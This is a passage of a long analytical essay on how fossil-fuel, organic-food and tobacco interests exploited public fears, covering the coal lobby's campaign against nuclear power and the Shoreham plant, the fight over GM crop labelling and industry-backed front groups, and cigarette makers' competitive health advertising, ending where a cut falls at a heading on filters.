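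Another commissioner, John Palfrey, had objected that the AEC was treating the risk as "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the manufacturers to bear. Palfrey supported nuclear power, but in private he was making the coal lobby's argument. He gave way. That summer David Pesonen, who had led the opposition to a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked him for the report, and Palfrey answered that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". In October Pesonen accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing it. The working papers became public only in 1973 and showed that Pesonen was right.

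Concealing the figures probably harmed public trust more than publishing them would have. An engineer can explain that a worst case assumes every safeguard fails at once in unfavourable weather, but it is much harder to explain why the agency denied having calculated it. Walker calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised" and concludes that the AEC's commitment to developing nuclear power had compromised its work as a regulator. He also thinks reactor scientists lost little, since the update mainly confirmed that an accident in a bigger plant would be worse.

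The coal lobby never used the number. In the spring of 1965 it reached an unwritten understanding with the AEC that agency representatives would stop attacking coal-fired plants over air pollution and coal representatives would stop attacking reactors over safety. The nuclear side could offer this because it had been making alarming claims of its own. Chauncey Starr, president of the reactor builder Atomics International, had asserted that an atomic plant might be 150,000 times safer than a fossil-fuel plant in routine operation.

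At the hearings that June, the coal associations focused on subsidies and mentioned the Brookhaven study only once, in passing. The coal and nuclear industries had strong motives to publicise each other's hazards, but they had agreed to keep quiet about them. The hazard of coal smoke was, if anything, understated. Walker found no proof that the industries made their agreement with the study in mind. Price-Anderson easily passed again.

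The campaign did not stop utilities from buying reactors. In June 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, in the middle of coal country, chose to build what was to be the largest atomic plant in the world. When the National Coal Policy Conference dissolved in 1971, the New York Times reported that some power economists thought its opposition had helped delay competition from atomic power. Adams believes the coal groups withdrew because environmentalists and students had taken over the fight. A Times article from January 1970 does describe the coal industry as cheerful about young people turning against reactors, but Adams offers no evidence that the industry had recruited them.

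On 6 May 1971 a White House aide, Will Kriegsman, wrote a memo about a private meeting between the coal industry and Nixon administration officials on the breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more fuel than it consumes. According to the Nixon Foundation's online summary, the coal representatives accepted nuclear research in principle but argued on grounds of public safety that the breeder needed another 25 to 30 years of it, while the AEC wanted a programme of 10 to 12 years. They also wanted money for new coal technology. The coal industry had an obvious interest in delay, but its timetable proved more realistic, because thirty years later the United States still had no commercial breeder.

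### The oilman and Friends of the Earth

The coal campaign is well documented but not widely known. A much more popular story is about Robert O. Anderson, the chairman of the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Nuclear advocates say that after the conservationist David Brower left the Sierra Club, Anderson gave him $200,000 to found Friends of the Earth because the new group would fight nuclear power. Isabelle Boemeke, a model who campaigns for nuclear energy, repeats the story in her book *Rad Future*.

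Drilled, a news outlet that usually investigates oil companies, asked two historians at Maastricht University, Cyrus Mody and Odinn Melsted, about the claim. Both called it a conspiracy theory. They traced it to a 1970 article in the left-wing magazine *Ramparts*, intended to show that big business had bought the environmental movement. Melsted found evidence only of a $10,000 pledge to set up a different body, the John Muir Institute, and another $60,000 to the institute for Brower's salary and the costs of a conference in 1970. Brower later said he had raised seed money for Friends of the Earth from a $30,000 publisher's advance.

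*Ramparts* had alleged that Anderson channelled the donation through the institute, so showing that the institute received the money does not fully refute the charge. Paying Brower's salary may have helped him to do other things. But the alleged motive does not fit the facts. Brower was not opposed to nuclear power as such at the time. He had objected to the proposed site of one plant, Diablo Canyon in California, and he attributed his later doubts about safety to a book published in 1970. Almost as soon as he had Anderson's money, he began campaigning against an Alaskan pipeline in which Atlantic Richfield had a stake, and Anderson stopped giving. Anderson's *New York Times* obituary described him as a supporter of nuclear power.

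Coal associations tried to suppress nuclear power through congressional testimony for thirteen years, so Drilled goes too far when it concludes that there is no good evidence of American fossil-fuel producers trying to do so. Drilled is also only partly right that oil hardly competed with reactors. Oil generated up to 16 per cent of American electricity as late as 1978, and nearly all of Long Island's, according to Atomic Insights' *Shoreham Chapter 2*.

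Fossil-fuel money has reached environmental groups on other occasions. Drilled notes that Aubrey McClendon, who made his fortune in natural gas, gave the Sierra Club $26 million between 2007 and 2012 to fight coal.

### What the oil dealers' page got right

Unlike Anderson, the Long Island heating-oil dealers put their names on what they paid for. Their full-page advertisement against the Shoreham reactor repeated the coal lobby's argument from 1964. The dealers wrote that insurers would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible losses and that the government had limited total liability to $560 million. They asked how safe the plant could be "if all these experts refuse to touch it".

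The page mentions engineers who resigned from the nuclear industry in February 1976, so it must have appeared after that. Several of its claims were true. Home insurance policies excluded nuclear accidents, and private insurers carried only a small part of the risk. The emergency cooling system, which floods a reactor's core if the normal water supply fails, had done badly in six small-scale tests.

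Other claims were wrong. The dealers wrote that the government's experts considered $7 billion the minimum damage from an accident, but that was the worst case in the 1957 study. They described Shoreham as virtually identical to Indian Point 3, a reactor north of New York City whose federal project manager had just resigned. Shoreham was a General Electric boiling-water reactor, while Indian Point 3 is a Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor. The cooling tests had also used a model of a pressurised-water reactor.

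A petition at the foot of the page called for a "Nuclear Responsibility Bill" and for conservation, solar, tidal and wind power, but did not mention oil. In Yandle's terms, the bootleggers, who stood to profit, had copied the demands of the Baptists, who objected on moral grounds.

The effect of the advertisements is hard to separate from everything else that went wrong at Shoreham. Local residents held their first protest in 1976, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *U.S. anti-nuclear activists and community members force closure of Shoreham*, and a group of mothers began raising health concerns at county meetings at about the same time. Opposition became considerable only after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, according to the historical note to Stony Brook University Libraries' *Shoreham and Three Mile Island Collection*.

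Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate who fought the Shoreham plant, told the Long Island Press that Three Mile Island was the first dagger, Chernobyl the second and Hurricane Gloria the last. Gloria came before Chernobyl, in 1985, but his point was that people had stopped trusting the utility. The storm left parts of Long Island without power for up to two weeks while the company's chairman stayed on holiday in Italy. The plant had also cost nearly $6 billion by the time it was ready. McCaffrey (1991), in *Shoreham's Construction*, concluded that many of the plant's fundamental problems were common throughout the industry, which suggests that a plant with no oil dealers nearby could have run into similar trouble.

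### Donations, newspapers and miners' MPs

Individual cases cannot show whether fossil-fuel interests mattered on a larger scale. The economists Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) tried to measure this in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* by comparing behaviour before and after the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986. They label their results preliminary, and Makarin's list of *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress* marks the paper "major revision coming".

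For the first test, the economists matched campaign donations from fossil-fuel companies to 37,203 votes cast by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014, and compared each member's votes over time. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely to vote for the nuclear industry's interests. Afterwards they were less likely to, mainly in close votes, where between 40 and 60 per cent of members voted yes. Fossil-fuel companies also increased their donations, compared with other firms, by about 40 per cent in the 1986 election cycle and 49 per cent over the following decade. Both increases are statistically weak, and part of the 1986 cycle came before the accident.

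Comparing members with themselves removes the effect of fixed loyalties, such as coming from a coal state, but a member or his voters may still have changed their minds after Chernobyl, and donors may then have rewarded him. The economists also counted a vote as anti-nuclear if it would hurt the industry's profits, so a vote against a subsidy would count whether or not the member was afraid of reactors.

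The economists collected the three largest daily newspapers in each state for the six months before and after the accident, and used ChatGPT to sort articles by their attitude to nuclear energy. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising after Chernobyl. But papers that had carried a larger share of such advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles after it, roughly a fifth more for a paper with twice the share. Until then, papers with larger and smaller shares had followed similar trends. The economists think that editors may have protected a source of income without being asked to. Another possible explanation is that papers with many oil and coal advertisers also had many readers who worked in those industries.

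The British evidence is the most persuasive of the three. Miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament, so the financial link is documented. After Chernobyl, these MPs gave about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than other MPs. The average for all MPs was 0.02. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. The miners' MPs also did not start talking more about hospitals, health or clean water, which counts against the idea that they simply cared more about public safety.

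However, the increase began in 1987 rather than in the months just after the accident. That year the government approved a new reactor at Sizewell, and a general election followed. The miners had lost a year-long strike in 1985 against a government that saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on them. An MP defending mining jobs would have spoken against reactors for reasons that had little to do with radiation. Of the anti-nuclear speeches, 43 per cent mentioned coal and only 10 per cent mentioned Chernobyl.

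All three results describe interests that took advantage of an existing fear. The Soviet accident caused the alarm, and donors, editors and sponsored MPs responded to it. The size of the accident's effect in the United States is also open to question. The economists show the number of operating reactors there levelling off after 1986. But utilities had placed no new orders since 1978, and the plants that opened in the 1980s were the last of those ordered earlier, so the number would have levelled off soon anyway.

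The economists' historical background also needs care, because they repeat the $200,000 Anderson story as fact, citing a book by F. William Engdahl, and take other examples from Adams's website. In their better, more recent example, the American Petroleum Institute, an oil and gas trade body, reportedly organised opposition to a Pennsylvania bill that would have counted nuclear power towards the state's clean-energy requirements. The campaign's name, No Nuclear Bailouts, repeats the coal lobby's subsidy argument from the 1960s.

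### Opponents with nothing to sell

The United Auto Workers and two other unions brought the first serious legal challenge to an American reactor. In 1956 the AEC had given a group of power companies a permit to build the Enrico Fermi reactor, an early breeder, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own safety advisers had reported that they lacked the evidence to be sure the design was safe. The unions, which had many members living nearby, won on appeal in 1960 but lost in the Supreme Court the next year. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody outside the plant was hurt. None of the three unions represented miners, whose union, the United Mine Workers, was a member of the coal industry's conference.

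In California, opponents argued that utilities were planning reactors too close to earthquake faults at Bodega Bay and Malibu. The AEC eventually turned down both sites. At Diablo Canyon, it found no evidence of major faulting and issued permits in 1968 and 1970, but a substantial fault zone was later discovered about two miles offshore.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of independent researchers, opposed the Pilgrim reactor near Boston. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) describes their objections, one of which was that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had let utilities build reactors ever closer to cities to save money on transmission lines. Many experts, including some AEC officials, considered distance from cities the public's most important protection. To be heard, the scientists had to take part in licensing proceedings that could last many months.

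Other kinds of power plants met local opposition too. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson 2019) compared power plants around the world and found that the economics of coal and hydroelectric plants, as well as nuclear ones, depended on how much autonomy local governments had. If rival fuel companies had been the main source of resistance, coal plants should have met less of it.

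### How dangerous was it?

Nuclear power is among the safest sources of electricity, measured by deaths per unit generated. Jacobin's *For and Against Climate Progress in the Atomic Garden* (2024) puts its death rate slightly below wind's and slightly above solar's. The usual estimates are a few hundredths of a death per terawatt-hour for all three, and about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. (A terawatt-hour is roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year.) Starr's figure of 150,000 times safer was therefore far too high, but the true ratio is still in the hundreds.

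Those averages include the accidents. Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident in history, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and United Nations agencies later projected up to 4,000 deaths among the people most heavily exposed. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* explains that most of the projected cancers would be too few to detect against the normal rate. Thyroid cancer is the exception, with visible epidemics in the most affected regions, though only 1 to 2 per cent of cases were fatal. The projected toll is still far below the estimate of 45,000 deaths that the AEC had kept to itself.

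Counting deaths leaves out much of the damage from Chernobyl. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that governments and others have spent nearly a trillion dollars on clean-up and compensation, and large areas are still uninhabitable forty years later. In 1991 Belarus spent 22 per cent of its national budget on dealing with the consequences.

Accidents have also been more frequent than the AEC's experts expected. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had two very large releases of radioactivity, at Chernobyl and, in 2011, at Fukushima in Japan. That is about one per 10,000 reactor-years, ten times the most pessimistic figure in the 1957 study. The Chernobyl reactor had design flaws and no Western-style containment building, so the rate for American plants should be lower. Even so, people in the 1960s had good reason to doubt the official probabilities,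 though predictions that an accident would kill tens of thousands have so far been wrong.

After Fukushima, Germany closed about half of its nuclear plants and burned more fossil fuel instead. Makarin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha that put the social cost of the switch at three to eight billion euros a year, mainly from air pollution.

Their own, much larger estimate is that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. They multiply the 389 reactors that were never built by about 816,000 years of life saved for each new plant. They warn against taking the total literally, partly because their pollution data begin only in 2001. The total is also probably too high because the 816,000 figure is for opening a plant, which often contains several reactors, while the 389 figure is for single reactors.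 *The Unseen Fallout* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) judges the pollution index behind the estimate to be on the high side as well, but considers it almost certain that Chernobyl killed more people by slowing reactor construction than by radiation.

Makarin and colleagues could not measure the slowdown's benefit, because meltdowns are too rare to show how many it prevented. They argue that the slowdown also made the remaining plants riskier, since democracies kept old reactors running instead of replacing them with safer designs. However, their risk figures come from a model based on a reactor's age and generation, and do not include the inspections and modifications that regulators imposed on those old plants after each accident.

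## Who profited from alarm over genetically modified crops?

Organic and natural-food companies gained customers from alarm over genetically modified crops, and by 2012 some of them were spending heavily to keep the alarm going. As with nuclear power, the companies joined a dispute that others had started. The seed and pesticide companies on the other side spent about four times as much on the largest public vote, and one of them secretly helped set up a seemingly independent group that attacked the organic industry. The warnings about eating the crops have not held up, though some of those about the effects of growing them have.

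A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by inserting a gene from another species. Most GM crops on sale survive a weedkiller, make a protein that kills certain insects, or do both. The weedkiller is usually glyphosate, which the American company Monsanto sold as Roundup, and the protein, called Bt, comes from a soil bacterium. Farmers began planting both kinds of crop on a large scale in 1996. Critics warned that the inserted genes could make food toxic or cause allergies, and that pollen would carry the genes into other fields and wild plants (gene flow). They also predicted that weeds would evolve resistance to the weedkiller and that a few corporations would control the seed supply.

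### The worry came before the money

Biologists were the first to call for caution. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some gene-splicing experiments until someone had assessed the risks. In 1983 the activist Jeremy Rifkin and several allied groups sued to stop an outdoor test of engineered bacteria meant to protect potato plants from frost. In 1990 Americans still spent only about $1 billion a year on organic products, and organic companies had little money for politics.

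Organic food companies' commercial stake grew when the US government defined "organic". A draft rule in 1997 left open whether organic farmers could use GM seed. More than 275,000 people sent comments, most of them hostile, and the final rule in 2000 banned GM seed from organic farming. From then on, anyone who wanted to avoid GM food had a reason to buy organic.

In 1999 Kay Hamilton of Promar International, a food consultancy, told an organic food conference that the organic industry's growth would be limited if the furore over genetic modification died down, according to Academics Review's *Organic Marketing Report* (2014). The report, which attacked the industry, turned out to have commercial ties of its own. It took Hamilton's remarks from a paper by critics of organic marketing, not from the conference's records.

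The dates show that organic companies did not invent the fear. They do not show how long it would have lasted without them.

### California's vote on labels

In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on most GM food sold in shops and banned sellers from calling it "natural". The full text, in Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 37, Mandatory Labeling of Genetically Engineered Food Initiative (2012)*, stated that genetic engineering could "introduce new toxicants and health concerns" and that GM crops threatened organic farmers with contamination. Certified organic food was exempt. The exemption was reasonable, since organic farmers already had to avoid GM seed, but it also spared organic sellers the new paperwork their competitors would face, which is close to a textbook case of raising rivals' costs.

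Published totals for the campaign differ. Center for Health Journalism's *What's in a name?* gives $54.6 million in contributions, $44 million of it from opponents, which leaves $10.6 million for supporters. Ballotpedia's *Donations to California's 2012 ballot propositions* gives $48.9 million. Three weeks before the vote, CELPC (2012), an environmental law centre at the University of California, Davis, reported $35.6 million against and $7.7 million in favour. In both sources that separate the two sides, opponents had more than four times as much. The largest donors listed in the Center for Health Journalism's article and News & Review's *Follow the money* mostly had something to sell.

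| Donor | Side | Amount | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monsanto | Against | $8.1 million | Sold GM seed and glyphosate |
| DuPont | Against | $5.4 million | Sold GM seed |
| Organic Consumers Association | For | $1.7 million | Campaign group with organic companies among its funders and partners |
| Mercola Health Resources | For | $1.1 million | Sold natural-health products |
| Kent Whealy | For | $1 million | Co-founder of a non-profit seed collection |
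| Nature's Path Foods | For | $0.7 million | Sold organic cereals |
| Dr. Bronner's Magic Soaps | For | $0.6 million | Sold organic soap |

Opponents of labeling also used fear, warning that labels would add up to $400 a year to a household's grocery bill. According to Philippidis, an editor at Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, the figure came from a consultants' report written for their side. In the official voter guide, they cited the American Council on Science and Health, alongside the World Health Organization, as a respected scientific body. The council took money from industry, and Monsanto later paid it to defend glyphosate.

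In a poll in late September, 61 per cent of voters favoured the measure and 25 per cent opposed it. It lost by 51.4 per cent to 48.6. The opponents' advertising probably accounts for some of the drop in support, but newspapers across the state also objected to the measure, mostly because it let private citizens sue grocers. Several of these newspapers supported labelling in principle.

### Professors for hire, or professors who agreed

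The Organic Consumers Association also funds U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that used freedom-of-information laws to obtain emails between professors at public universities and GM companies. The New York Times reporter Eric Lipton used these emails in a front-page article in September 2015. The Times also made its own records requests, including some for the emails of academics with ties to the organic industry, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

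The best-known professor in the emails was Kevin Folta, a plant scientist at the University of Florida. A Monsanto manager proposed giving him an unrestricted grant and called it "a great 3rd-party approach to developing the advocacy" (Addady, 2015, *Academics join lobbying war between GMO and organic industries*). Ketchum, a public-relations company working for the industry, also gave Folta draft answers for the website GMO Answers, and he posted them almost word for word under his own name. Folta told the Times that he had defended GM crops before anyone offered him money, because he believed they were safe.

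In August 2013 Monsanto executive Eric Sachs also emailed nine academics seven topics for short policy papers, suggesting one or two of the academics for each topic. Mother Jones found that in December 2014 the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that promotes biotechnology, published articles closely resembling those proposals without mentioning Monsanto. There was no specific evidence that the company had paid for them. Calestous Juma of Harvard, who wrote the article on the dangers of rejecting GM crops, said he had based it on his own earlier book.

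A company using the third-party technique can find academics who already agree with it, choose the subjects it wants the public to read about, and pay to distribute the results. Industry also used this method with regulators. Bruce Chassy, a food scientist at the University of Illinois, spent months urging the Environmental Protection Agency to drop a proposal to tighten rules on the pesticides in insect-resistant seeds. An industry lobbyist helped arrange his meeting there, and the agency dropped the proposal.

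Organic companies also funded an academic, the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook. He had been chief scientist of the Organic Center, which the organic industry funded, and said he left because "people were just not listening". Many of the same backers, including Organic Valley, Whole Foods and the organic yoghurt maker Stonyfield, then supported him at Washington State University. Stonyfield's chairman, Gary Hirshberg, led Just Label It, a national campaign for labelling genetically modified food. He told the New York Times, "of course it helps to have an academic scientist explain it."

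One of Benbrook's studies concluded that organic milk contained healthier fats. Organic Valley gave $45,000 towards it and one of the company's managers was a co-author, and both facts were public. The Genetic Literacy Project says that the organic industry also gave $120,000 to promote the study in the media, which Benbrook did not disclose, and that organic companies paid for all his research at the university. The same website published the papers resembling Sachs's list, and its article's lead author worked for the American Council on Science and Health, so readers should check the emails it cites before accepting its conclusions.

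### Academics Review

The most elaborate case of a hidden sponsor involved the group Academics Review. Chassy and David Tribe, a food scientist at the University of Melbourne, launched its website in March 2010 and described themselves as independent professors. U.S. Right to Know later published emails about how the group began. An organic-industry ally funds U.S. Right to Know, so its commentary is partisan, but it also put the emails in a public archive at the University of California, San Francisco.

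On 11 March 2010, Chassy discussed the idea with Jay Byrne, Monsanto's former director of corporate communications. Byrne suggested that he and Val Giddings, a former vice president of a biotechnology trade association, could connect companies to the project in a way that protected its "credibility and independence". Byrne was also compiling a list for Monsanto of critics who he said "mean money for a range of well heeled corporations". Chassy wrote that he would love to find a prominent name in the organic world "from which to launch ballistic missiles".

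The correspondents then discussed funding, according to a timeline that U.S. Right to Know compiled. In November 2010 Giddings and Chassy discussed who might pay for a rebuttal of a paper critical of GM soy. Chassy wrote that Monsanto might write the rebuttal itself and pay the group to post it. A week later Sachs offered to encourage trade associations to support Academics Review. The key, he wrote, was "keeping Monsanto in the background so as not to harm the credibility". In August 2011 Giddings sent a funding proposal to the Council for Biotechnology Information, a trade group funded by the largest pesticide and seed companies.

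The attack on organic food appeared on 8 April 2014. In its press release, Academics Review (2014) accused the organic industry of "intentionally-deceptive marketing" and claimed that consumers had spent hundreds of billions of dollars because of false beliefs about safety and nutrition. The group said that an international panel of independent experts had reviewed the findings, that it accepted no money for specific research, and that it had no conflicts of interest. Two of the four reviewers named in the report were Chassy and Tribe themselves. A third, the consultant Graham Brookes, had joined Chassy in seeking money from the soybean industry for the rebuttal.

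Tax records show that the Council for Biotechnology Information gave Academics Review $650,000 between 2014 and 2016, equal to about four-fifths of the group's spending from 2013 to 2016. About half of that money went on two conferences that trained scientists and journalists to promote GM crops. The records do not show that the council paid for the organic report, so the statement about specific research may have been literally true. The denial of any conflict of interest is much harder to defend, because Chassy had spent years seeking industry money for the group with a Monsanto executive's help. Monsanto had also paid him $57,000 over two years to travel, write and speak about GM crops.

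### What the disclosure leaves standing

The disclosure disproves the report's claim to independence, but readers can check many of its facts for themselves. Dan Glickman, the agriculture secretary who introduced the government's organic seal, did call it "a marketing tool" and not a statement about safety. In a 2005 survey for his former department, 70 per cent of consumers thought food with the seal was safer and 65 per cent thought it was healthier. Organic companies knew that fear increased sales. Hirshberg told a marketing conference at Yale in 2013 that the most effective story for consumers was whether food involved pesticides, not whether it was organic. His company had already released a rap video in which he sang of "poisons in our soil, poisons in our air".

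The economist Jayson Lusk, who has studied consumers' beliefs about organic food, read the report before it was known that the academics who wrote it had hidden their sponsors. In *Organics, misinformation, and fear-based marketing*, he drew on his own research to agree that organic marketing had misled many people. This did not trouble him much, because he expects companies to exaggerate, as Nike does with its basketball players. He was more troubled by supposedly objective academics who spread misinformation.

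Organic companies answered that their labels were accurate. In FoodNavigator-USA's *The organic food industry has been engaged in a 'multi-decade public disinformation campaign'*, Laura Batcha of the Organic Trade Association called describing how farmers raise food "truthful and transparent". The words on the label were accurate, but a promise of no GM ingredients also implies that something is wrong with them, and the company never has to defend that implication. Katherine Paul of the Organic Consumers Association conceded in the same article that it was still unsettled whether organic food is more nutritious.

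The report's larger conclusions do not hold up. It claimed to find no evidence that anyone without ties to the organic industry had played a significant part in creating consumers' fears. Yet its own history of the organic boom begins with a television programme about the use on apples of Alar, a chemical that the Environmental Protection Agency had declared a carcinogen. It also cited a 2012 Stanford review that found no strong evidence that organic food is more nutritious, but left out the review's finding that eating organic food may reduce exposure to pesticide residues and antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

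The claim about hundreds of billions of dollars depends on attributing nearly all organic food sales over 25 years to deception. In an industry survey the report cites, only 22 per cent of families said they bought organic food to avoid GM ingredients. That is a sizeable group, but pesticides, antibiotics and general health all mattered more.

### Which warnings were right?

*Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, is the most thorough review of the safety evidence. The committee examined about 900 studies and found no persuasive evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten very little. Rates of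 cancer, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease and autism showed no pattern that pointed to GM food. Comparing whole countries could miss a small effect, but not the large increases in disease that some campaigners had described.

Commercial ties affected this review too. In 2017 Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported that six of the committee's twenty members had financial conflicts of interest that the report had not disclosed. It therefore helps that researchers funded by the European Union, where many governments opposed GM crops, reached a similar result. They fed a herbicide-tolerant GM maize to rats for two years and reported in 2019 that it caused no harm.

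The French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini had claimed in 2012 that the same maize gave rats tumours. His study used groups of ten animals from a strain that often develops tumours anyway. The journal retracted his paper a year later, though another journal republished it. Giddings, the industry consultant behind Academics Review, coordinated a letter from scientists urging the first journal's editor to reconsider the paper. The scientists' criticism was sound, though his involvement was a reason to check it.

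Allergy was a reasonable concern that testing mostly dealt with. In the 1990s an American seed company put a Brazil-nut gene into soybeans to improve animal feed, found that the soybeans contained an allergen, and abandoned the product before selling any. In 2000 a GM maize approved only for animals turned up in taco shells and led to a large recall, but government scientists who tested people reporting reactions found no sign of an allergy to it. These cases show that the hazard was possible and that regulators needed to check for it, but not that the foods that passed were dangerous.

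The warnings about farming held up better. The committee called weeds that had evolved resistance to glyphosate a major agricultural problem. Farmers had relied on the chemical so heavily that the few weeds able to survive it spread. The text of Proposition 37 had attributed hundreds of millions of pounds of extra herbicide to GM crops, and Benbrook had published an estimate of that size for the Organic Center in 2009. Companies with a commercial interest had paid for his work, but the resistance he described was real. But the committee also said that the weight of herbicide applied is a poor measure of harm, because some herbicides are much more toxic than others.

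Insect-resistant crops allowed many farmers to spray less insecticide, though some insects evolved resistance where farmers did not leave enough ordinary plants nearby. Genes from GM crops also spread to other plants. The committee found no case where this had damaged a wild ecosystem, but it cost farmers money. In 2006 traces of an unapproved GM rice reached the American supply and disrupted exports, and Bayer, the German company responsible, later agreed to pay growers $750 million.

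Worries about corporate control also had a basis. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture reported in 2023 that two companies, Bayer and Corteva, sold more than half of the country's maize, soybean and cotton seed. The price of seed for crops grown mainly from GM varieties had risen 463 per cent since 1990, while crop prices had risen 56 per cent. Part of the increase reflects better seed, which farmers chose to pay for.

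The safety of glyphosate is a separate dispute, since someone could reasonably conclude that GM maize is safe to eat and still want to know more about the weedkiller sprayed on it. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, while American and European regulators have judged it unlikely to cause cancer at the doses people encounter. Five days after the classification, Academics Review posted an article attacking the decision. A confidential Monsanto plan listed the group among the "industry partners" the company would use to discredit the agency.

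### Europe's pesticide makers

In 1998, European governments stopped approving new GM crops for several years. The usual explanation is that consumers were frightened, especially after mad cow disease had damaged their trust in food regulators. *Explaining Europe's Resistance to Agricultural Biotechnology* (2004), by the agricultural economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman, offers another explanation, that some European industries gained from the resistance.

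According to one argument, slow approval of GM crops protected the pesticide sales of European companies such as Bayer, BASF and Syngenta. It also gave them time to catch up in GM seed, where Monsanto and other American companies led. GM crops threatened pesticide sales because a plant that makes its own insecticide needs less spraying, and a plant that survives glyphosate lets a farmer use that one cheap chemical in place of several specialised weedkillers. On this account, European farmers also had less reason than Americans to object to slow approvals, because subsidies already encouraged them to produce a surplus.

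The evidence for this is only about who stood to gain. There is nothing like Brown's letters to Edison, and no known document shows a European pesticide company paying for the campaign against GM crops. Some of the companies' behaviour is evidence against it. Novartis, one of Syngenta's parent companies, won European approval for an insect-resistant maize in 1997, and Zeneca, the other, was already selling GM tomato purée in British supermarkets. BASF spent years seeking approval for a GM potato and moved the headquarters of its plant-science business to the United States in 2012 because Europeans would not accept the technology. The risk to their chemical sales may have made the companies lobby less hard for GM crops, but that is difficult to test.

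Their interests have since changed. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. That year, the European Court of Justice ruled that existing GM law covered plants altered by newer gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA. Companies then pressed for looser rules, which received final approval from the European Parliament on 17 June 2026. A coalition of 30 European farming and food organisations welcomed the vote, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026).

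*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the two categories of plants created by the new law, Regulation 2026/1388. Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could have produced will follow a simplified procedure. Plants with more extensive changes will stay under GM law and need a risk assessment. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot use the simplified procedure, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*. Most of the first GM crops had these traits, and critics' warnings about weeds proved right for the herbicide-tolerant ones. The rules will apply from around mid-2028.

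Opponents wanted labels and stronger protection against patents. In a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), critics accused Parliament of failing farmers, consumers and plant breeders. Under the deal negotiated in December 2025, companies must label seed in the lighter category but not the food made from it. Organic producers, who are not allowed to use such seed, and food companies that promise GM-free products will have to rely on their suppliers' paperwork, because laboratories often cannot tell a small edit from a natural mutation.

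## When did tobacco companies spread fear, and when did they deny it?

Individual cigarette makers frightened smokers to win them from other brands, mostly between the 1920s and the late 1950s. From 1954 they also jointly paid for research and publicity to persuade the public that nobody had proved smoking dangerous. Since about 2000 the largest companies have supported rules that burden smaller competitors more than themselves. One of them, Reynolds, spent years warning officials about illegal electronic cigarettes, then launched one that regulators also called illegal. Smoking was dangerous throughout, so the companies were closer to the truth when they frightened each other's customers than when they reassured the public.

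### Fear as a weapon between brands

Organic food companies paid to warn shoppers about other people's crops, but a cigarette maker that warned smokers about cigarettes was also warning them about its own. John Calfee disputed many economists' assumption that no company would do this in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (1985). He was then a staff economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising.

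The six companies that dominated the American market had a common interest in keeping smokers calm, but each could also gain by reminding smokers of the danger and offering its own brand as the safer choice. If the warning led some people to quit, all the companies would share the loss, while the advertiser would get all the customers who switched brands. Small companies had the most to gain, because they had few customers of their own to lose and could win many from their larger rivals.

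Suppose an advertisement makes 3 per cent of all smokers quit and persuades 1 per cent of the rivals' remaining customers to switch. Whether the advertiser gains or loses customers overall depends on its market share.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers before | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Customers who quit smoking | 180 | 900 |
| Customers won from rivals | 912 | 679 |
| Net change | +732 | −221 |

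The industry loses 3,000 customers in both cases. With these figures, the advertisement benefits any company with less than about 24 per cent of the market. If several small companies run such advertisements at once, they win many of their new customers from each other, and each advertisement drives a few more people away from cigarettes.

Companies were advertising like this long before anyone had linked smoking to cancer. Smokers already joked about "coffin nails", and the makers of Old Gold asked them "Why risk sore throats?" In the 1920s the American Tobacco Company targeted candy with the slogan "Reach for a Lucky instead of a sweet". Candy sellers responded with antismoking brochures, one of which warned that a cigarette would "poison with nicotine every organ of your body", as Calfee recounts in a magazine version of his argument. The candy sellers had a commercial motive and no good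 evidence, but they were more or less right. The US Surgeon General concluded in 2004 that smoking harms nearly every organ, although the brochure was wrong to claim that it also dries up the blood.

The FTC objected to health claims of this kind because it considered all the main brands equally harmless. It reasoned that any company calling its own brand less harmful was deceiving the public. In a 1950 case against R. J. Reynolds, it found that moderate smoking was "not appreciably harmful" to healthy people who were used to it. But two careful studies published that year found a strong link between smoking and lung cancer.

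### Filters, 1952 to 1954

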